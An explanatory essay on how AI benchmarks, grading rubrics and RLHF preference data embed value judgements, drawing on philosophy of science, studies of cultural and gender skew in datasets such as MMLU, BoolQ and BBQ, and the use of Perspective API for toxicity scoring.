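# Value presuppositions in AI benchmarks, rating rubrics and preference data

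## What does it mean for a benchmark, a rubric or a preference label to presuppose a value?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly use benchmarks, rubrics and preference data to tell better answers from worse ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with point weights, for grading a free-form answer. Preference data record which answer to a prompt a rater chose over one or more others. The people, and now sometimes models, that supply these labels, grades and choices are called annotators.

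Each instrument reduces someone's judgement of quality to a number or a label. Sometimes nobody would dispute the judgement, as with 7 × 8 = 56. But it often concerns a question on which people disagree, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request or whose dialect is proper, and the score doesn't show which side its makers took.

### Who makes the instruments, and who relies on them

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues write that benchmarks helped buyers choose between computers in the 1960s. They describe today's version as a dataset plus a metric that a research community has adopted for comparing methods. One widely used benchmark is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions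 by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has a ground truth, the label that counts as correct in scoring, and a model's score is the share of questions on which it picks that label.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks. Of these, 43.3% contain items their own authors wrote, 42.6% reuse items from earlier benchmarks and 31.2% include items that a language model generated. Exact matching against an answer key determines at least part of the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks.

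Rubrics are used for tasks where an answer key is little help, such as comforting a widow or explaining a contract. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing. In AI, experts write some rubrics, models draft others, and sometimes the two work together. The grader is often an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers in place of a human. *PReMISE* (2026) points out that one judge with two different rubrics amounts to two different evaluators. Rewording a rubric can therefore change a model's score even when the model stays the same. Rubric scores can also steer training, as in *Autorubric* (2026), which uses them as the reward that a model learns to increase.

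Preference data matter chiefly because they are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much annotators would like the answer. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

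The bridge from choices to numbers is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls the backbone of reward modelling. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(annotator chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. Lambert objects that this one number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used. Some interfaces allow a tie, while others require a choice even from annotators who have no preference.

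Many people who did not produce the results use them. Engineers use scores to decide which version of a model to develop further, and customers use them to pick a product. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) also lists operators, regulators and journalists as users, and notes that the European Union's AI Act requires benchmarking of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that benchmark results inform the company's decisions about safety and deployment. Companies can also make money from measuring models. Arena, which ranks models by asking people to compare their answers, reached annualised revenue of roughly $100 million in 2026, according to Lambert.

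### What counts as a value presupposition

The term "value presupposition" comes from the philosophy of science. The philosopher Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, examines findings such as "long commutes are associated with lower well-being". Researchers can test this claim empirically, but somebody must first define well-being by deciding what it is for a life to go well. Alexandrova calls a claim "mixed" if it asserts a causal or statistical relation and defines at least one of its variables in a way that presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement. Judgements about scientific virtues such as simplicity and explanatory power do not make a claim mixed. A claim can be mixed even if the researcher did not make the value judgement personally, because using a standard questionnaire means relying on its designer's view.

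"This training method makes the model more helpful" has the same structure. For AI instruments, then, a value presupposition is a judgement about what is good, right or important that one must accept for a score or label to mean what it is said to mean. The last few words matter a good deal. "Annotator 17 clicked on answer B" presupposes next to nothing. "Answer B is better" presupposes a standard of better, and also that annotator 17 is a fit person to apply it. (Philosophers disagree over whether any measurement can do without such judgements.)

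A related idea is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues illustrate its parts with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The concept is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. People can argue about whether the task is a good proxy for the concept without discussing ethics. But to judge whether a test measures harmlessness, they must first say what a harm is. Among the benchmarks that define their concept, Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions contested. That figure isn't a count of value presuppositions, because researchers also disagree about what "reasoning" means, and much of that disagreement is about minds and machines and has little to do with morality.

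Value presuppositions are also different from plain mistakes. The makers of a benchmark would accept corrections to its mistakes once they saw the evidence, but a value presupposition remains even when everyone agrees on the facts. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some hidden tests required details that the instructions had never mentioned, so correct programs failed. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, and found only 668 acceptable without changes. They repaired another 1,143, and the accuracy of eight leading models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on items where the original question or answer had been wrong.

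It takes some work to tell labeling errors from real disagreement. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to give a reason for every label and then, in a second round, to judge whether each label and its reason were valid. A label with an invalid reason is an error, but when different labels on the same item have valid reasons, the annotators read the item differently. These annotators were judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is less contentious than ethics, and some disputes are still hard to classify. Zhai and colleagues left 689 questions marked "uncertain", in part because experts could not agree or the answer depended on a convention.

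Value presuppositions also differ from unrepresentative samples, though people confuse the two. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks in which several had too many questions about men and about Western places. If the stated aim is to test knowledge of the whole world, that is a sampling fault, and more questions about other people and places would fix it. But the makers must still decide what the sample should represent, such as whether to give equal space to every country, every person or every topic that users ask about. More data can't settle that, because the choice is a judgement about which facts are worth knowing.

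Some instruments openly state the value they measure. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) scores answers by how well they fit a Christian view of the good life, as its title makes clear. A reader who rejects that view can still learn from the score. But a declared standard can become a presupposition when people interpret the scores without it. In Moral Scenarios, one part of MMLU, models judge whether a character has done something clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". In the item that *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) reproduces, the character drives very fast, first on a racetrack and then in the suburbs. Read literally, the question is a factual one about American opinion. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues average Moral Scenarios into the same total as chemistry and marketing, and treat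 low scores on it as worrying because future models will need to understand what is ethical. By 2026, *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) described it as a widely adopted benchmark for moral decision-making in general, with no mention of the country or the year.

### Where values enter

Between the first idea for a test and the final score there are at least six places where a value can get in.

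- Someone chooses the task. MMLU's 57 subjects include US foreign policy, so knowing it earns credit. Alexandrova would say that deciding what is worth studying does not by itself make a finding value-laden, and that seems right for a score labelled "US foreign policy". It is less clear once the label on the total reads "knowledge".
- Someone defines the concept. Alexandrova cites a 2010 study by Kahneman and Deaton in which high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but left their emotional well-being unimproved. Whether growth makes people better off then depends on which of the two one calls well-being.
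- Someone fixes the correct answer. For the racetrack question, the key takes ordinary American opinion as the standard.
- Someone sets the weights, if only by leaving them equal. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, found that evaluators commonly treat different kinds of failure as equivalent. OpenAI's team weighted InstructGPT's goals in two ways: helpfulness to the user came first in training, truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.
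- Someone picks the annotators. OpenAI screened its contractors partly on how often they agreed with its own researchers.
- Someone pools the annotators' answers. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, labels from its members should perhaps count for more, which a plain average rules out. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a diagnostic for whether a labelling task behaves as if it had one shared truth or several valid readings, and so whether averaging makes sense in the first place.

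### One prompt, three instruments

Suppose a user writes: "My father is 84 and keeps falling. He refuses to move into a care home. My sister and I can't go on like this. What should we do?" The father's right to run his own life conflicts here with his family's duty to keep him safe. Cultures, families and siblings rank the two differently.

Suppose a benchmark author turns the message into a multiple-choice item for a test of "social reasoning". Option A is to respect his decision and arrange help at home. Option B is to arrange the move, since his safety is the family's responsibility. The answer key marks A as correct. A model that picks B loses a point and looks slightly worse at reasoning, although it may have understood the situation fully and ranked his safety above his decision. Changing the key to B would presuppose the opposite ranking. Adding a third option, "it depends on what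 he and the family can manage", and marking it correct would presuppose that neither consideration has priority, which plenty of people on both sides would deny. The author could avoid presupposing any ranking by asking what the law of a named country allows, but that is a different question, and a factual one.

A rubric gives the author more room. An invented one might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
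|---|---|
| Explains that the father may decide for himself while he has mental capacity | +8 |
| Suggests practical help at home | +5 |
| Recognises that his children have duties towards him | +2 |
| Encourages the family to overrule him | −6 |

An answer that defends the father's choice and recommends a visiting carer gets 13 points even if it never mentions duty. An answer that suggests the carer, takes the children's duties seriously and concludes that they should insist on the move gets 1 point. The points rank autonomy above family duty, although the rubric never states that ranking and each line looks sensible on its own.

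Leaving out the points doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the rubric only lists "respects the father's autonomy" and "respects the family's duties", and one answer meets only the first criterion while another meets only the second. The rubric doesn't determine which answer is better. If an LLM judge picks one anyway, it has supplied the missing ranking itself, which *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) calls silent value completion. Judges can avoid this when clearly instructed. When the paper's tests told them to defer whenever criteria conflicted, models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. A rubric without such an instruction leaves the ranking to the judge.

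Values are even harder to see in preference data. An annotator reads two replies, equally warm and equally long, one siding with the father and one with the children, and clicks on the first. The dataset stores the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply, but not the reason for the choice. Perhaps the annotator believes in autonomy, or perhaps the first reply just had a better opening sentence. For most of InstructGPT's comparisons, only one contractor supplied a label, so a dataset like that would have no second opinion from, say, someone who grew up living with a grandparent. By the formula above, training raises the chosen reply's score relative to the other's. If annotators click the same way on prompts about whom to marry and whether to move back home, the reward model can learn to favour answers that put the individual before the family, without anyone having written that rule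 down. RLHF then trains a chatbot to give those answers.

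## Can a benchmark be free of values?

Philosophers debated values in measurement long before AI benchmarks existed, usually in terms of the value-free ideal. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) describes this as the ideal that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings, though scientists may still choose their questions on moral grounds. Most philosophers who write about values in science now reject the ideal, and several of their arguments also apply to AI tests.

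### Pass marks and the cost of mistakes

Suppose a company tests whether its model gives dangerous medical advice, and will release the model if it passes. The classic argument that such a test can't be value-free comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
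3. So to accept one, a scientist has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make moral judgements as part of their job.

Rudner would require high confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting such a claim inductive risk.

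A little arithmetic shows how this works for the company. Say that releasing a safe model does an amount of good g, releasing an unsafe one does an amount of harm h, and holding the model back does neither. If p is the probability that the model is safe, release does more good than harm on average when

p × g > (1 − p) × h, which is the same as p > h / (g + h)

If the harm is nine times the good, the company should want to be 90% sure, and if it is 99 times the good, 99% sure. Nothing about the model determines which ratio is right.

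The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument from the final verdict to all the steps before it. In an example that Betz retells, scientists deciding whether dioxins cause cancer have to interpret ambiguous data, set a significance level, and choose between a model with a safe threshold and one without. Each choice raises the risk either of shutting down useful industry needlessly or of exposing people to a poison. Rudner thinks scientists can't avoid value judgements here, but Betz replies that they could always roll a die. Douglas has the better version of the argument, which is that rolling a die would be irresponsible because a choice with serious consequences for other people ought to take those consequences into account.

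Benchmarks involve such choices even when they have no pass mark. Branford and Kraft point out that the choice of metric can hide rare cases of a disease. If 10 of 1,000 patients are ill, a model that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses every patient who needs treatment. That model would score zero if the metric were the share of ill patients found, but a model that calls everyone ill would then get full marks.

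Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, answered Rudner by denying the first premise. He argued that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to users, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Jeffrey imagines a physician who may give a polio vaccine to a child and a vet who may give it to a pet monkey. Suppose the probability that the batch contains no active virus is 95%, and that the vet needs 80% and the physician 99.9%. If the scientist reports 95%, the vet can use the batch and the physician can decline it, whereas accepting the batch would endanger the child and rejecting it would needlessly keep the vet from using it.

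Rudner had anticipated this argument. He wrote that reporting a probability of 95% means accepting a hypothesis about the probability. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either. This is hard to believe, since anyone who publishes 95% has chosen it over 90%. Jeffrey did call Rudner's objection one of the weightiest against his view, and he admitted that physics books state Maxwell's equations without attaching probabilities to them.

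Betz's defence is better because it doesn't need exact probabilities. Scientists can give a range, show how the result changes with the significance level, or say only what they have been unable to rule out. Betz takes this approach from the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding, from a poorly known process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each. Douglas objects that someone must still judge whether the hedge is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as "Africa is larger than Australia", at which point nobody worries about inductive risk.

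This hasn't settled the matter. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers must make value judgements for deep-seated practical reasons. But Jeffrey's and Betz's arguments fit benchmarks better than climate reports. Climate scientists have to condense a huge literature into a few usable sentences, whereas a benchmark's makers can publish every answer and let each reader choose a pass mark. "The model gave dangerous advice in 40 of 1,000 cases" is about as certain as a count can be. A regulator can then decide whether 40 is too many, and Betz thinks that in a democracy legitimate institutions should make such decisions.

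The trouble is the word "dangerous". No amount of care with the number helps with that.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers call "dangerous", "toxic" and "helpful" thick concepts because they both describe a thing and evaluate it. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) gives the example of "open-minded", which describes how people respond to new evidence and also praises them for it.

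Someone therefore has to decide which answers count as helpful, and describing the answers in more detail cannot settle that. So findings about helpfulness are mixed claims, like the finding about commuting and well-being that Alexandrova examines.

In *Value-Added Science*, Alexandrova separates this problem from inductive risk, where values determine how much evidence one needs. For example, testing a model on a million questions would leave little statistical error in the estimate of how often it gives answers of a given kind, but it would not settle the dispute over whether those answers are helpful. Betz concedes that his defence does not address the objection from thick concepts.

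A defender of the value-free ideal can still make the finding conditional on the value judgement, as in "if everything on this list counts as dangerous, then 4% of the answers were dangerous". Betz holds that such conditional findings respect the ideal because the scientist no longer asserts the value judgement. This is logically sound, but people who read a safety score want to know whether the model is dangerous, and they care about the list only so far as it captures danger. Anyone who quotes the score, including in a press release or sales pitch, also has to state the condition.

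Alexandrova would rather keep mixed claims in science and set rules for making them. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she argues that researchers are objective when they make value judgements openly, include the relevant parties and attend to conflicts between values. *Is Well-being a Number?* reports that psychologists mostly check a well-being questionnaire against other questionnaires or easily observed behaviour, and set philosophical arguments aside as unscientific. This makes the question of what well-being is look technical and hides the value judgements involved. An AI team would make the same mistake if it validated a new test of helpfulness only by showing that its results agree with those of an older test.

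In practice, Betz and Alexandrova ask for much the same first step, writing down the definition. Alexandrova also wants whoever writes it to consult the people it affects.

### The comparison with IQ tests

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that machine-learning benchmarks have the same structure as IQ tests. Both use standard tasks and numerical scores, and sometimes weight the tasks to produce an overall ranking. "Intelligent" is a thick concept, one that praises someone while purporting to describe their abilities. Test makers make value judgments when they decide which abilities to include and which kinds of validity to insist on. Values also enter through path dependence, in which a test and the methods that do well on it reinforce each other.

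Psychologists have tried to solve the first problem with statistics. One common IQ test has up to 15 tasks, including vocabulary and visual puzzles, and people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Charles Spearman proposed estimating a single hidden factor, called g, behind these correlations. It accounts for nearly half of the variation in IQ scores. If intelligence is g, perhaps nobody needs an opinion about which abilities matter.

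Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that g covers only the most general level of ability. Researchers still disagree about how many narrower domains there are, such as working memory, and what they cover. They also worry that g itself may change depending on which tasks are used. How a test is used also influences what it covers. Binet and Simon made the first IQ test in 1905 to pick out pupils with learning difficulties and separate them from the rest. Later, schools in Britain used such tests to sort children into longer, more academic courses or shorter, less academic ones.

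They conclude that value-neutral benchmarks are impossible, but the comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. They count any consideration about which actions or outcomes are more worth pursuing as an ethical value. By that standard, deciding to test algebra is an ethical choice. Rudner, who himself rejected value-free science, thought arguments from the choice of problems "utterly too frail", since opponents can reply, as Betz does, that the choice comes before the science starts.

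The modest view that a test can be objective relative to a stated purpose is still defensible. Binet and Simon's test was meant to find pupils who struggled in class, and even someone who hated the idea of separating those pupils could agree about how well it found them. Raji and colleagues don't deny that benchmarks are useful for particular tasks, but they object when researchers call a finite test "general". They compare this to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the whole wide world, where Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

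Stating a benchmark's purpose honestly does not prevent path dependence, though. The benchmark can still determine which methods people develop, because researchers largely justify new methods by beating the best previous result on a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), following the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, calls this practice the "iron rule" of machine learning.

### Hardt's defence of rankings

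Hardt thinks this competition is why the field advanced. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) and his essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems both begin with the critics' case. The essay adds the ethical charges that benchmarks perpetuate biases, depend on badly treated annotators and favour big companies. "All of this is true," Hardt writes. Quanta Magazine's October interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), presents him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

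Hardt's scientific case rests on rankings. A model's accuracy on one set of images is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the order of the models mostly stays the same. Popular models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the far larger ImageNet, and the ImageNet order carries over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking. Hardt's group also reports, in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, that when annotators are unreliable, the best policy for benchmarking is to collect just one label per item.

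This finding is good evidence that some choices matter less than critics suppose. If models rank in the same order whichever pictures are used, the makers' taste in pictures can't have determined the ranking. Hardt doesn't offer the finding as proof that benchmarks are value-free.

Still, all these datasets reward the same thing, correctly naming what is in a picture. Two safety tests could easily rank the same models in opposite orders if one penalises refusals and the other penalises compliance. A shared view about politeness also differs from random noise in the labels, because it pushes every label the same way.

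Hardt himself says the stability has also weakened with language models. Some models have trained on more test-like material than others, so he suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Benchmarks that combine many tasks work rather like elections. The more diverse the tasks, the more sensitive the result can be to irrelevant changes, and adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark can change the order of the top models.

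### A mathematics test with machine-checked answers

If any benchmark is value-free, it should be one in mathematics. Such a benchmark might consist of 200 theorems written in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check step by step, and give a model one point for each proof the checker accepts. There are no annotators, so nobody has to choose them or average their opinions. Rudner, drawing on the philosopher W. V. Quine, would say that even adopting a system of logic involves a practical choice. Perhaps it does, but it is hard to think of anyone whose interests that choice would affect here.

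"Model A proved 130 of these 200 theorems" presupposes no moral or political judgement at all. "Model A is better at mathematics" is another matter. Suppose half the theorems are in algebra and half in statistics, and two models get these results:

| | Algebra | Statistics | Total with 100 of each | Total with 50 algebra and 150 statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 130 | 105 |
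| Model B | 60% | 60% | 120 | 120 |

A wins the first test and B wins the second, though neither model has changed. Which is better overall depends on how much each subject matters. If A had won in both subjects, it would have won with any mix of them, and nobody would have to judge how much each one matters. So the makers can remove most of the problem by publishing results for each subject.

The concept being measured also leaves some room for value judgements. Branford and Kraft note that a software engineer may want to know how accurate a model's mathematics is in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thought. One score may not serve both of them. But a reader who knows what the test contains can usually tell whether it answers their question, so for a user choosing a model, the remaining value judgements are small and easy to correct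 for.

A benchmark's values matter more when money and prestige depend on the score. Branford and Kraft discuss FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard problems that the company Epoch AI paid expert mathematicians to write. OpenAI funded it and used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. The two companies had agreed to keep their partnership secret until then, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Each answer is still either correct or incorrect, but readers have reason to ask whether the score reflected ability or memory, and who decides which mathematics AI companies compete on.

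### What remains when every value is declared

Branford and Kraft build a wider argument on the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. For Young, injustice occurs when social processes routinely favour some groups and hold others back. Oppression is injustice that limits people's ability to develop and express themselves, and Young distinguishes five forms of it. Branford and Kraft find four of these in benchmarking, all except violence. They argue that the harm can come from many individually defensible decisions. They call this an *avoidable* structural injustice because powerful companies could change the arrangement and don't.

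Declaring every value would help with some of this and not with the rest:

| Form of oppression | How it appears in benchmarking | Would declaring the values end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural imperialism | One group's standards pass for neutral ones | Mostly, though the declared standard could remain dominant |
| Powerlessness | Users take scores on trust, and researchers compete on terms they didn't set | For users in part, for researchers hardly at all |
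| Marginalisation | Work on less-resourced languages, or by groups without much computing power, gets little recognition | No |
| Exploitation | Many researchers work to raise scores, while large companies collect most of the benefit | No |

The charge of cultural imperialism depends most on benchmarks concealing where their standards come from. Branford and Kraft write that the authority of benchmarks depends partly on "obscuring that particularity", meaning the fact that the standards come from a particular source. A reader is probably more likely to discount a score labelled "toxic according to this company's classifier" than one labelled "toxic".

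Marginalisation can happen even when a benchmark's makers are open about what it tests. If developers labelled a benchmark "English only", researchers working on Yoruba would get no more credit than before. Branford and Kraft also give an economic reason. Data are expensive, so companies buy the data that raise their scores, and a test of Western knowledge gives them little reason to pay for any other kind. That incentive would remain however openly the makers described the test.

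It is less clear how much of the harm comes from benchmarks. A company might neglect a language because few of its speakers are paying customers, and might still neglect it if the language had a famous benchmark. To separate the two causes, one could compare languages with similar markets, some with prominent benchmarks and some without. Branford and Kraft make no such comparison, and their argument for a causal link rests mainly on incentives.

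Beyond disclosure, they propose local tests for particular uses, repeated over time, and they want regulators to provide places where the people affected can contest the results.

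## Which values have been found in widely used benchmarks?

Researchers can partly measure whether a benchmark treats one group's standards as everyone's. They have counted the people and places in knowledge tests and recomputed old toxicity scores to see whether the results change. For tests of culture and morality, they have relied more on close reading, so that evidence is less firm.

### Which facts count as knowledge

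Many benchmarks ask factual questions, such as "Did the Queen have any brothers or sisters?" from BoolQ. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) matched the names in 20 such benchmarks to Wikidata, a public database that includes people's genders and places' locations, and counted the genders and locations.

The benchmarks are heavily skewed in the countries, religions and genders they mention. The United States accounts for 56% of the location names in BoolQ and the United Kingdom for another 9%. In StrategyQA the shares are 31% and 15%, followed by Brazil and Japan at 4% each. Christianity or Catholicism is among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 benchmarks that mention religion often enough to compare. Men clearly outnumber women in the benchmarks that draw on Wikipedia, including DROP, which asks about history articles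 and summaries of American football games.

Questions about no particular person also refer to men more often than women. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, 179 questions contain "he", "man" or "his", and only 49 contain "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". One asks, "He was working hard on his sculpture, what was he practicing?" The question would be no harder if the sculptor were a woman, so the imbalance probably doesn't affect scores much, but it shows whom the question writers pictured by default. The locations matter more, because a model can do well on BoolQ while knowing very little about Nigeria, and a developer who looks only at the score won't notice.

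One finding from Kraft and colleagues is doubtful. They report that in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the most common male occupations include several kinds of athlete, while the women are mostly entertainers. But the people in GSM8K are mostly invented characters who do things like buy apples and share sweets. If the matching software linked a character's first name to a famous footballer, the occupation came from Wikidata, not from the problem.

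The makers of these benchmarks don't seem to have aimed for balance. Of the 30 benchmark papers that Kraft and colleagues read, none gave better social representation as a motive. Two thirds used the word "diverse" or "diversity", but when referring to varied topics, questions or vocabulary.

Unlike Kraft and colleagues, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) tested whether the skew changes which model comes out ahead. Their paper, *Global MMLU*, examined MMLU, which developers often translate by machine to test models in other languages. They had 200 annotators review 2,850 of its questions, 50 from each subject, and mark those that require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The annotators marked 28% of the questions overall, 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics. Of the questions tied to a region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Of those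 tied to a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and about three quarters of these required knowledge of the United States.

Using a question about US law, translated into Swahili, to measure how good a model is for Swahili speakers presupposes that US law is among the things they most need a model to know.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the whole sample, on the culture-bound questions alone, and on the remaining questions. They averaged the rank changes over 42 languages.

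| Questions | Number | Share from the humanities | Models that changed rank | Total places moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 2,850 | 23% | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Not culture-bound | 2,058 | 10% | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Culture-bound | 792 | 56% | 5.7 | 7.3 |

Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that culture-bound questions distort rankings. The evidence is weaker than it looks, for reasons unrelated to culture. The questions that aren't culture-bound make up 72% of the baseline, so a ranking based on them would resemble the baseline ranking anyway. The culture-bound set has only 792 questions, compared with 2,058 in the other set, so its rankings are noisier. It also has far more humanities questions. A fairer comparison would use 792 randomly chosen questions with the same mix of subjects. The changes in ranking are also small. An average of 5.7 models moved a total of 7.3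 places, which is a little over one place each.

It is well established that a large part of MMLU tests knowledge of the West, but it is less clear how much this changes how models rank. Singh and colleagues' advice to report the two sets of questions separately is good either way, because it lets readers ignore questions that don't matter to them, such as those on US accounting for a reader in Nairobi.

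### Culture as a set of national facts

One response to a Western knowledge test is to write tests about other cultures. Some cover foods and holidays. NormAd describes everyday situations in 75 countries, and the model has to judge whether somebody's behaviour is acceptable there. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 benchmarks of this broad kind by its own count, though its table has 21 rows. They include tests of stereotypes and of moral judgement. Anthropologists mostly think of culture as something people do in particular situations, argue about and change. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for places where the benchmarks assume otherwise and found six recurring faults.

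| Fault | Benchmarks with it (of 21) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Takes material from websites whose users are mostly Western, urban and male | 20 | Social Chemistry 101, which uses Reddit |
| Lets a few annotators speak for a whole group | 16 | SeaExam |
| Reduces moral judgement to survey-style ratings | 7 | NormAd |
| Treats a country as a culture | 6 | CulturalAtlas, with statements that begin "In Chinese culture" |
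| Assumes that members of a culture agree | 6 | Moral Stories |
| Leaves out the context that gives a norm its meaning | 4 | MoralBench |

By the review's count, the confusion of countries with cultures affects fewer than a third of the benchmarks, though the abstract puts this fault near the top. Reliance on a narrow group of websites and annotators is much more common.

SeaExam, which covers Southeast Asia, combines these faults by putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. A hypothetical item might ask whether a dinner guest there should bring a bottle of wine. A Muslim family in Kuala Lumpur and a Buddhist family in Bangkok might well give different answers, and so might two neighbours in Singapore, so any answer key would be wrong for some of them. A model that answered "it depends on the family" would get no credit, although a sensible local would say the same.

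These counts rest on the judgement of one team, AlKhamissi and colleagues, who picked the benchmarks by hand and don't claim that the sample is representative. Their text and table disagree in places. For instance, they criticise the BBQ benchmark in the text for presenting stereotypes without their social history, but don't mark it as lacking context in the table. They also didn't measure whether fixing any of the faults would change a model's score.

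*BBQ* (2021) was designed to detect bias, but it carries assumptions of its own. Each item describes a scene with two people and asks a question such as "Who was forgetful?" If the scene doesn't include the answer, the correct response is "not known", and a model that names the older person is relying on a stereotype. The items cover nine categories of bias, and for each stereotype *BBQ* cites a source that identifies it as harmful. This limits the test to documented stereotypes, and those it includes are largely American.

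*KoBBQ* (2023) adapts BBQ, a bias test built around American prejudices, for South Korea. It keeps some items, changes the target group in others and drops those that make no sense there. It also adds four categories of bias that BBQ lacks. A model with many Korean prejudices could pass a direct translation of BBQ by avoiding American ones.

Correcting a bias requires some idea of what an unbiased test would look like. BBQ took its idea from the literature on American stereotypes. The annotators for Global MMLU chose from a menu that included "African Culture" and "Latin American Culture" as single options. That menu is good enough to show that MMLU leans towards the West, but a new test that gave each option an equal share would treat Africa, with its more than fifty countries, as one culture. KoBBQ treats Korea as a unit, though Koreans of different ages and regions presumably have different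 prejudices. Correction is still worthwhile, since KoBBQ is plainly a better test than a translation of BBQ for a chatbot with Korean users.

### Toxicity as one company's classifier scores it

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) gives models the first halves of 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models wrote 25 continuations for each prompt, and a classifier gave each continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Even when the prompt was not toxic, GPT-3 had a 50% chance of producing at least one continuation out of the 25 that scored 0.5 or higher.

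The classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. Gehman and colleagues had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score, far more than people could read. When they checked some of it by hand, their judgements matched Perspective's on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 texts generated by GPT-2. They also warned that such tools overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities or uses African American English.

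Other researchers used Perspective anyway. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 61 papers that evaluated language models with it and 29 that used it to filter training text. *GLaM* (2021) combined it with RealToxicityPrompts to test a large Google model, and Stanford's widely used benchmark suite HELM includes the same combination. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (May 2026) still relied on the classifier, while noting that it may flag African American English as toxic.

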